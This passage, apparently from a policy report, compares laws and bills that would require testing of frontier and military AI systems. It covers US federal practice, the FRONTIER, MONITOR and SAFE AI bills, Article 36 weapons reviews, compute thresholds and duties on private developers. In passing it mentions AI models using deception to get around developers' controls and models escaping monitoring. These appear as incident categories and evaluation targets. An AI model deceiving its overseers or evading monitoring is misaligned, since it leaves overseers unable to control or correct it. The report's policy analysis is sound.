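Chinese authorities publish lists of registered services and can order a company to correct or suspend a service that breaks the rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government "holds veto power" over the AI products available to its citizens. The institute is warning against checks by the White House, but its description fits the registration system reasonably well.

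### US federal practice

No US federal statute requires anyone to test a frontier model before release, but the government has influenced several releases since June 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Washington's attitude changed sharply in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and computer security.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that section 3 instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies must then design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model counts as a covered model. Developers can give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

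The order expressly states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Under licensing, a system may not be built or released until an authority approves it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute to support it, and the order cites none.

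Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to much the same effect, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

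On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI objected to making such vetting normal practice in the long run.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Lee and Lawfare also speak of de facto licensing. The label fits the effect on both companies, but their cases differ in law. Anthropic faced a government order under export rules, which restrict access by foreigners and set no safety test, while OpenAI agreed to a request. A developer that declines to share its next model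 breaks no published testing rule, though after June it has reason to fear that the government might act against it in another way.

Federal practice is therefore hard to describe on the six points. It affects the few companies with the most capable models before they release them, and the government uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models count. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. A company cannot look up what result would satisfy the government. NYU Stern's centre is more hopeful about the benchmark, since a compulsory regime would also need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

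Most recently, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering several ways to write federal AI oversight into law. The most detailed text began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. According to IAPP, less than three months before the draft appeared, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.

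A shorter bill followed on 23 July, which Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced with six sponsors from both parties. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations.
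- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

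Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments it made under its safety framework. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, within 72 hours.

A large developer, such as the company in the example, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor to check each year whether it has complied. It must report every three months on the risks from internal use. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the bill gives nobody the power to reject it on safety grounds, so the requirement is not a safety licence.

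Only very large developers have to meet a standard that they did not write. Under the FRONTIER Act, they must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to assess whether their risk management is adequate. It is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Like the proportionality rule for attacks in the law of war, this test compares two very different things and sets no ratio between them.

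At least every six months, the verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must file a supplementary report within a week.

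An unfavorable report does not by itself stop a release. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million for each day of a violation, apply to companies that fail to hire a verifier, withhold access or miss a reporting deadline. They do not expressly cover a company that reports on time but fails to make a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary would have to specify by regulation when correction is mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order, with written reasons and conditions for lifting it, that suspends or restricts a model's development, release or internal use. This power covers frontier developers in every tier.

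The first of these checks could be due a year and a half or more after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Once the first verifier is licensed, very large developers would have up to a year to undergo their first assessment.

Unlike the state laws, the Great American AI Act did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, and it omitted deceptive models from its list of safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The July bill followed the state definitions on both points. It would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable assessment by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

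Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and other proposals

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first days of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also supply the statutory basis that Just Security says the June order lacks.

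The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

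The draft would also regulate development itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other law or bill described here controls the pace of development in this way, and neither does Article 36.

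Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The main weakness that Hashim and colleagues identify is that, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

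John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned of the talks in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the three bills above, this one would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published any text.

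Another Senate bill would have required access to new models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 in Trump's order, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep advanced systems out of commerce until an official test showed that they met its safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the Department of Energy would run the testing programme, which would include deliberate attacks on the models and third-party evaluations.

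Groups outside Congress have written drafts too. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The draft would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Anthropic has also circulated a draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

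### Comparison

Under current law, the company in the example must evaluate its model if it sells in the EU and register it if it offers the model to the Chinese public. In California, it must publish its framework and results. No Western law in force would make it wait for an official's approval. A dash in the table marks a point that public accounts of a law or proposal do not settle.

| Law or proposal | Binds | Systems | When | Test or standard | Made public | After a failure |
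|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (in force) | States | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | From study to adoption | Lawfulness of normal or expected use | Nothing | Article 36 specifies no consequence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (enacted; postponement proposed in 2025) | Mainly providers | Listed purposes and product safety components; no military systems | Before sale, and after substantial modification | Conformity with the Act's requirements | Database entry for most listed purposes | Withdrawal; fine of up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
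| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (in force) | Providers | General-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | By release, then continuing | State-of-the-art evaluation; no pass mark | Summary of training data | Restriction or recall; fine of up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500m | Models above 10²⁶ operations | By release; regular reports on internal use | The developer's own framework | Framework and summary of results | Up to $1m per violation |
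| New York RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Large developers | Frontier models | Largely as in California | The developer's own framework | Framework | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois law (enacted) | Frontier developers | Frontier models | — | Safety framework | Transparency duties | — |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Companies serving the public | Generative AI able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Before public release | At least 90% acceptable answers | List of registered services | Correction or suspension |
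| US federal practice (since June 2026) | Formally nobody | Most capable models, with a classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | Nothing | Pressure to limit release; export controls |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Models above 10²⁶ operations | By release; assessments at least every six months for the top tier | Own framework; for the top tier, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Framework, results, redacted audits | Up to $1m a day; emergency order |
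| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers | Advanced models | Before release | Approval after independent verification | — | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Frontier models | Before internal or external deployment | Government tests and standards | Transparency duties | Blocked release; civil penalties; liability |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks (no text) | Developers | Most advanced models | — | Duty of care | — | Blocked release, open to court challenge |
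| AI Threat Prevention Act (campaign group's draft) | — | Dangerous AI systems | Before use or deployment | Independent safety tests | — | Outright ban for the most dangerous |

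## Which AI systems the duty would cover

Article 36 applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the Protocol defines none of these terms. States have had to decide for themselves what the terms cover, and they have not all reached the same answer. Four examples help illustrate the range of systems that might be covered: an autonomous air-defence system, a program that nominates targets, a navigation tool, and a general-purpose model that a contractor later builds into military software.

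### Four systems under weapons law

A weapon is usually understood to be an instrument for carrying out attacks. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a purely defensive system can be a weapon. Buchan's example is Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. It identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit a populated area, works out when it can safely shoot them down given the falling debris, decides whether to fire, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. These steps form an unbroken chain from spotting a projectile to engaging it, so Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, including its software, as one weapon system.

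The Israeli magazine +972, on which Buchan relies, reported that Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Lavender does not fire weapons itself. In Buchan's summary, analysts check the names it produces, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and other officers plan the strikes. The Israeli military disputed such accounts in 2024, describing the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that it used AI to identify militants.

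Buchan argues that Lavender needs a review because it is a means of warfare. This term covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a surveillance system that collects and processes information the force uses in targeting. Lavender helps people find enemies to attack, and Buchan does not think it matters that a human makes the final decision. Some scholars instead class such decision-support systems as methods of warfare, like high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks. The label has little practical effect, because Article 36 requires a review of both means and methods.

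The dispute over the facts has little effect on the classification, because a database that officers consult when they choose targets still processes information for targeting. The dispute matters more during the review, when the reviewer needs to know whether the software proposes names or only stores them, and how carefully anyone checks them.

Buchan says Article 36 does not cover software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate. This boundary is not very sharp, because a map that marks schools and hospitals can inform the choice of a target, and navigation software that steers a missile is part of the weapon. To classify such a tool, a reviewer has to know how the armed forces will use its output.

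When a company trains a general-purpose model, the model is not a weapon, and no state is yet studying or acquiring it as one. Vestner and Borgesano argue in their article for the Lieber Institute that software of civilian origin should undergo a legal review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Whether Article 36 then applies depends on what the model is used for. If a contractor uses it to build a system that summarises intercepted calls for officers choosing targets, that system is a means of warfare, but a system that drafts orders for spare parts is not.

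The model may even be a weapon if an army wants it for breaking into enemy networks. Buchan lists France, Germany and Japan among the states that count some purely digital harm, such as disabling a computer system or deleting data, as an attack. But Vestner and Borgesano exclude cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict. On their view, an intelligence service could acquire the same model for peacetime break-ins without a weapons review.

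The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether it reviews a component depends on whether that component counts as part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland ask whether a component is integral to the weapon, and they include a targeting sensor installed in a missile system. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, is narrower. It covers only components that a weapon needs to operate and that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, this excludes the sensor and perhaps the software that selects the target.

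A program like Lavender, which is not connected to any weapon, would probably fall outside both definitions. American military lawyers may still advise on such a program, but the policy that Buchan describes does not require them to review it. The American rule is easier to apply, since officials can usually recognise a weapon, but it suits AI poorly, because software that nominates a person for attack can affect who dies as much as the choice of bomb does.

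### Between weapons law and civilian AI law

Some military AI systems fall outside the testing requirements of both weapons law and civilian law. The EU AI Act excludes systems made only for military use, whether or not they count as weapons. For example, a defence ministry might order a program that advises the army which captured people to keep in detention. The program would probably not be a means of warfare, because it does not affect the army's ability to attack, and the Act would exclude it because its purpose is purely military. The law on detention would still govern how the army treats its prisoners, but neither Article 36 nor the Act would require anyone to check the program in advance.

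| System | Article 36, on Buchan's reading | US weapons review | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous air-defence system | Covered as a weapon system | Covered | Excluded |
| Target-nominating program | Covered as a means of warfare | Probably not covered | Excluded |
| Navigation tool made for an army | Not covered, unless it guides a weapon | Not covered, unless it is part of a weapon | Excluded |
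| Detention program made for an army | Probably not covered | Not covered | Excluded |
| General-purpose model, as first released | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Military targeting software built on that model | Covered as a means of warfare | Probably not covered | Excluded |

Civilian law may require the developer of a general-purpose model to test for catastrophic misuse, but those tests do not cover whether an army could lawfully use the model to choose targets. The ministry's reviewer considers that question later, when assessing the finished military product, and may know little about the model inside it.

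Copeland's functional approach would close most of the gap for military systems. The duty would cover every AI system that performs or informs an act regulated by international law, which would include the detention program and Lavender but not software for ordering spare parts. No similar rule exists for civilian models, because a model with thousands of uses has no single function to examine.

### Four possible triggers

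A law needs a trigger, a fact about a system that brings it under the duty. The main candidates are the system's intended use, its foreseeable effects, the amount of computation used to train it, and its measured capability. Each would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

The EU bases its list of high-risk purposes on intended use. This is a convenient trigger for testing because a developer knows the intended use early on. But a duty to test everything intended for armed forces would cover even a navigation tool and miss an AI system built to discover medicines. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites research showing that drug-discovery systems can readily be repurposed to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which are not on any official watchlist.

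A trigger based on foreseeable effects would cover the drug-discovery system, now that the danger is known. If "foreseeable" were read loosely, developers of most image-recognition software would also have to test their systems, since someone could, for example, retrain a crop-monitoring model to recognise military vehicles. But the trigger would miss abilities that nobody predicted. Some researchers believe that certain abilities appear in large models and cannot be predicted from smaller ones. If a larger chatbot unexpectedly learned to write working attack code during training, its developer would have had no duty to look for that ability beforehand.

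A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and an authority can check it against records of chips and data centres. However, a compute threshold catches old, inefficient models that smaller successors have overtaken, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out. Such a threshold also misses specialised systems. According to Gupta and Reddie, the Ukrainian military is deploying models with only millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models and run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a high-end AI chip.

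Measured capability is closest to what the law is meant to address, but using it as a trigger is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The result also depends on the choice of test. One benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, mainly measures knowledge. A trigger based on such scores would cover the kind of model Gupta and Reddie describe, which can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors but cannot design a workable synthesis.

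A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that standard evaluations limit how much computation an AI agent may spend on a task, and that raising the limit changes the measured capability. In March 2026, AISI published results suggesting that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cyber tasks. An agent that fails to break into a network under a low limit might therefore escape the duty, then succeed for a customer who pays for more computation.

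### The argument in *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie want the law to regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects. The "mirage" of their title is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, and that restricting this power is therefore enough to prevent misuse. Besides the Ukrainian models, they cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They also cite Chinese developers who trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export controls.

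Gupta and Reddie define the systems to be covered by their use and capability instead of by compute. They call an AI system weaponised if somebody deliberately uses it to cause bodily, digital or psychological harm, to gain an "asymmetric advantage" in conflict, or to help substantially with either. A system also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" to serve these ends. Considering intent distinguishes a terrorist from a researcher who studies the same poisons, but Gupta and Reddie concede that intent is hard to prove and insufficient for prevention. They therefore include a system that can design new pathogens or exploit unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. The system must be able to cause harm immediately or after only modest changes, which excludes the crop-monitoring model.

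This definition depends on a forecast of how much work a modification would take. If retraining the crop model turned out to take an afternoon instead of months, the model would have been misclassified from the start. "Psychological harm" and "asymmetric advantage" are also broad terms. Gupta and Reddie use "asymmetric advantage" to exclude routine commercial efficiency, but they include logistics software that shifts the balance between attack and defence. An ordinary software supplier may find it hard to tell the two apart.

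Gupta and Reddie base their approach on humanitarian law, which they describe as judging weapons by their effects rather than their physical form. They write that Article 36 reviews cover "foreseeable use". That is broader than the "normal or expected use" in the ICRC's guide, so weapons law supports their approach better for military software than for commercial models that strangers might misuse.

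Gupta and Reddie also object to compute thresholds on political grounds. In January 2025 the US government issued export rules that used chip performance and training compute to define advanced AI. Within four months it announced that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. It later allowed sales of high-end chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that such reversals were easy because nobody had defined the harm the rules were meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that lifting them was safe.

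This evidence concerns export controls, which deny people chips or models. A testing threshold only determines who has to test, so if it covers a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary test. The small military models are also weaker evidence against compute thresholds in civilian law than they appear, because Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 already requires it to review new targeting software of any size.

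A rule based on use may also apply too late, because the model may be impossible to recall by the time the use is known. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people can copy and modify the model, and nobody can retrieve every copy. A duty that begins with a harmful use would then fall on the last user, who may be a criminal with no intention of testing it. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Even then, damage may occur before anyone notices.

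This reply defeats a trigger based on use alone, but it is weaker against Gupta and Reddie's full proposal, because their capability criterion applies before anyone has used the system. They want the federal testing body CAISI to design and continuously update tests of whether models can perform dangerous tasks, and a secure public computing facility to host the models during testing. A cyber test, for example, would measure how quickly and how often a model produces working attacks on vulnerable software. The Commerce Department would also have to revise its compute thresholds in light of the results, for instance if they showed that a few mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous application.

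The proposal would require anyone who wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities to demonstrate that those capabilities do not materially increase risk. This would apply to makers of new chips and owners of large datasets as well as model developers. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck, and that developers could optimise their models for the tests. An authority with limited staff would still need an easy way to decide which models to test first.

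### How well compute thresholds hold up

In 2024, compute looked like a good measure for that first screening. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that developers were getting more capable models from ever larger training runs, and that more capable models posed greater risks. It already advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Newer evidence has weakened the link between compute and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the training of Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's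 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a further statement that many of the models used "considerably less". It also reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the total covers both pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, and the training that follows it.

Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not have needed a release report under California's SB 53, which, according to the National Law Review, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it still counts as a frontier developer and must follow its safety framework. But a new company that trained only efficient models below the threshold could match the capability of those Claude models and have no obligations under SB 53.

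"Most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold still covers the models that matter most today. But this is a guess. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. Since informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three, an authority that wants to enforce a compute threshold will need the developer's records.

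A fixed threshold also covers fewer models of a given capability as algorithms improve. The Reason Foundation writes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. The software company in the earlier example used 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, a rival could build an equally capable model 16 months later with 10²⁶, which is just low enough to avoid the American threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover such models for almost six years. If efficiency doubled every six months instead, the American threshold would stop covering them after six months and the European one after a little over two years.

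Lowering the threshold brings in more harmless models. Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

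Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so no single number can account for both. SB 53 has California's Department of Technology review its definitions every year and recommend changes, which helps if the legislature acts on them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could respond only when the law covers too many models.

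OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a different measure for limits on AI development. This loss shows how poorly a model predicts text before its later training, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Radar Digital cautions that the scores came from different test configurations. Even so, a testing duty triggered by loss could miss models that improved mainly through later training.

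Anthropic would instead combine measurements of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. Kaplan and Pachocki are discussing when developers should slow down, but anyone drafting a law on testing has to solve the same measurement problem.

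The evidence favours using compute only to decide which models must take a short screening test, with a threshold nearer 10²⁵ than 10²⁶. Models that showed dangerous abilities in that test, when given a generous computing budget, would then face the full duty. Smaller models would need another route to the test, such as a power for the authority to order it when it has evidence of a dangerous ability. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the threshold would cover a few hundred models by the end of 2028, a manageable number for a short test but a heavy load for assessments that take months.

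## Whether companies and universities should be bound as well as states

A law that specifies which systems need testing must also specify who tests them. Article 36 names only states, but private companies now build much of the software that armed forces use, and universities do a good deal of the research behind it. The article can cover companies and universities indirectly, when a state hires or pays them. Lawyers disagree about how much private work this leaves out.

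### Where Article 36 stops

Buchan counts work done on a state's behalf as the state's own "study" of a weapon, which is enough to require a review. If a defence ministry contracts a company to develop a drone, or pays a university to research one, the ministry must review it. Software developed for the police needs a review once the state decides that it has a military use. Sari and Evans are slightly more cautious about funding, writing that the duty "may" apply when Britain sponsors private work through schemes such as its Defence and Security Accelerator, which has funded 461 small and medium-sized companies since 2016.

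Sari and Evans conclude that Article 36 does not apply while a company studies, designs or develops a weapon independently of government. This gap mattered less when ministries specified most weapons and paid for their development. But Helsing, a defence company founded in 2021, used venture capital to develop its HX-2 strike drone and its Altra decision-support software. Anduril, an American competitor, advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". British defence start-ups reportedly raised €243 million from private investors in the first seven months of 2025.

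Britain must review a privately developed strike drone before adopting it, but by then the design may be nearly finished. If the reviewer finds a legal problem, the ministry can pay for a redesign, restrict the drone so heavily that it loses much of its value, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect more calls to compromise on legal requirements as these options become more expensive and the weapon is needed more urgently. They also say that some privately developed decision-support software and cloud services may go unreviewed even when they are bought, because they may not count as weapons, means or methods of warfare.

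Buchan thinks Article 36 can apply to private work earlier than this. A state that licenses arms exports has to examine what it licenses. Buchan considers this examination a "study", so the state must review the weapon even if its own forces will never use it. The same is true when an arms control treaty obliges a state to stop private actors from developing or supplying a particular weapon. Buchan cites a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders for this reading.

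Buchan's other argument relies on the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which requires a state to do everything possible to make everyone under its jurisdiction comply. Buchan infers that states must prevent private actors from developing or supplying weapons that don't comply with that law. Sari and Evans accept part of the premise, since the British government reads the duty as covering everyone within its jurisdiction. But they point out that few rules of humanitarian law deal with the design of weapons. Article 36 does not forbid a state from developing or owning a weapon it could never lawfully use. Since no such rule binds Britain, it is not obliged to impose one on its companies.

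Sari and Evans have the better argument on development, except for weapons such as chemical arms that a treaty forbids anyone to make. Buchan's view is more persuasive on supply, because a state that lets a company ship an indiscriminate weapon to an army at war can foresee how the army will use it. The argument from export licences is sound but covers only part of the problem, because companies that sell only to their own government don't need a licence, and those that apply for one have usually finished the product already.

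### Indirect legal duties on companies

Other laws do apply to companies. Suppose a British start-up uses private money to write the target-nominating program from the earlier example, then sells it to the ministry and a foreign army. The table lists the main rules that would affect the start-up, most of which Sari and Evans describe.

| Rule | What it means for the start-up | When it takes effect |
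|---|---|---|
| Criminal law on grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions | Its staff must not help anyone commit one | When somebody uses the program |
| State responsibility | The state answers for work that it instructs, directs or controls | During such work |
| Export licensing | It needs a licence to sell abroad | Before export |
| Procurement contract | It must supply the tests and data that the contract specifies | Usually from signature |
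| UN and OECD business standards | It should respect humanitarian law, but has no legal duty under these standards | Mainly during armed conflict |

Criminal law has the harshest penalties and takes effect last. Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it an offence for anyone to commit a grave breach, or to help someone else commit one, even if the breach happens abroad. One such breach is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An employee who keeps the program running for a commander they know is launching such attacks might therefore face prosecution. Sari and Evans cite a Swedish prosecution for complicity in war crimes in Sudan and a French ruling on the cement company Lafarge.

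Humanitarian law can also apply to individual employees. According to the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), it covers what civilians, including technology company employees, do in the context of an armed conflict and in association with it. Training an image classifier in peacetime would not normally meet this condition, even if an army later uses the classifier to choose targets.

If the start-up runs the program on the ministry's instructions or under its direction or control, international law treats the start-up's conduct as the state's. The duty to make sure this work complies with humanitarian law still falls on the ministry, which therefore has a strong reason to supervise the start-up closely.

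Export control applies somewhat earlier. The British government will not grant a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law. Because this test considers the buyer's likely conduct as well as the product, the government might refuse a licence for an accurate program or grant one for a poorly tested program, depending on the buyer's record.

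The non-binding standards are similarly limited. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (2023) say that businesses should respect humanitarian law in armed conflict, so they don't cover design work in peacetime. Nearly 60 states support the Montreux Document, a statement of good practice for private military and security companies. Sari and Evans think that, read broadly, it might cover the suppliers of the language models behind the Maven Smart System, which the US military has used in its operations in Iran.

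Procurement is a ministry's best chance to influence design, if it acts early. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical purchase into six phases, from assessing the need to reviewing the result. Two are especially useful for testing. When the ministry specifies its requirements, it can turn legal principles into conditions that a supplier can be tested on. It can then use the contract negotiations to decide what the supplier must deliver and prove, including test results, and who is accountable for which failures.

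In 2022 the US Defense Department planned standard contract language for AI that would cover independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if the military cannot use a system in line with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin write that it remains unclear how such guidance works when the department is trying to buy AI much faster. The British Ministry of Defence's new procurement model aims to complete digital programmes within three years, but includes no explanation of how the ministry's commitment to responsible AI fits in.

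A contract also depends on what both sides will accept. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) discusses a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had limited military use of its models. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from branding the company a "supply chain risk". Bechrakis asks who is responsible for the use of force when private designers shape the conditions for it long before a battle. A contract can settle such a dispute for one customer and one product, but the tests that a weapon needs should not depend on which side has more bargaining power.

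Most of these rules therefore apply when somebody uses or exports a system, and few apply while engineers are designing it. A start-up may still consider humanitarian law from the beginning, but one that doesn't can finish its program without breaking any of these rules.

### The case for binding companies directly

The developer makes many of the choices that determine whether an army can use a system lawfully. In a May 2026 article on the ICRC's blog, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Goussac list among these choices the training data, the level of autonomy, the test conditions, and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target.

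Choosing the threshold, for example, can look like a technical matter. Suppose the program gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be a fighter, and nominates everyone who scores above 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would put fewer civilians on the list, but the program would also miss more fighters. An engineer may pick the threshold a year before the ministry sees the program. The officer who later approves the nominations sees only names, and may not know that a threshold exists.

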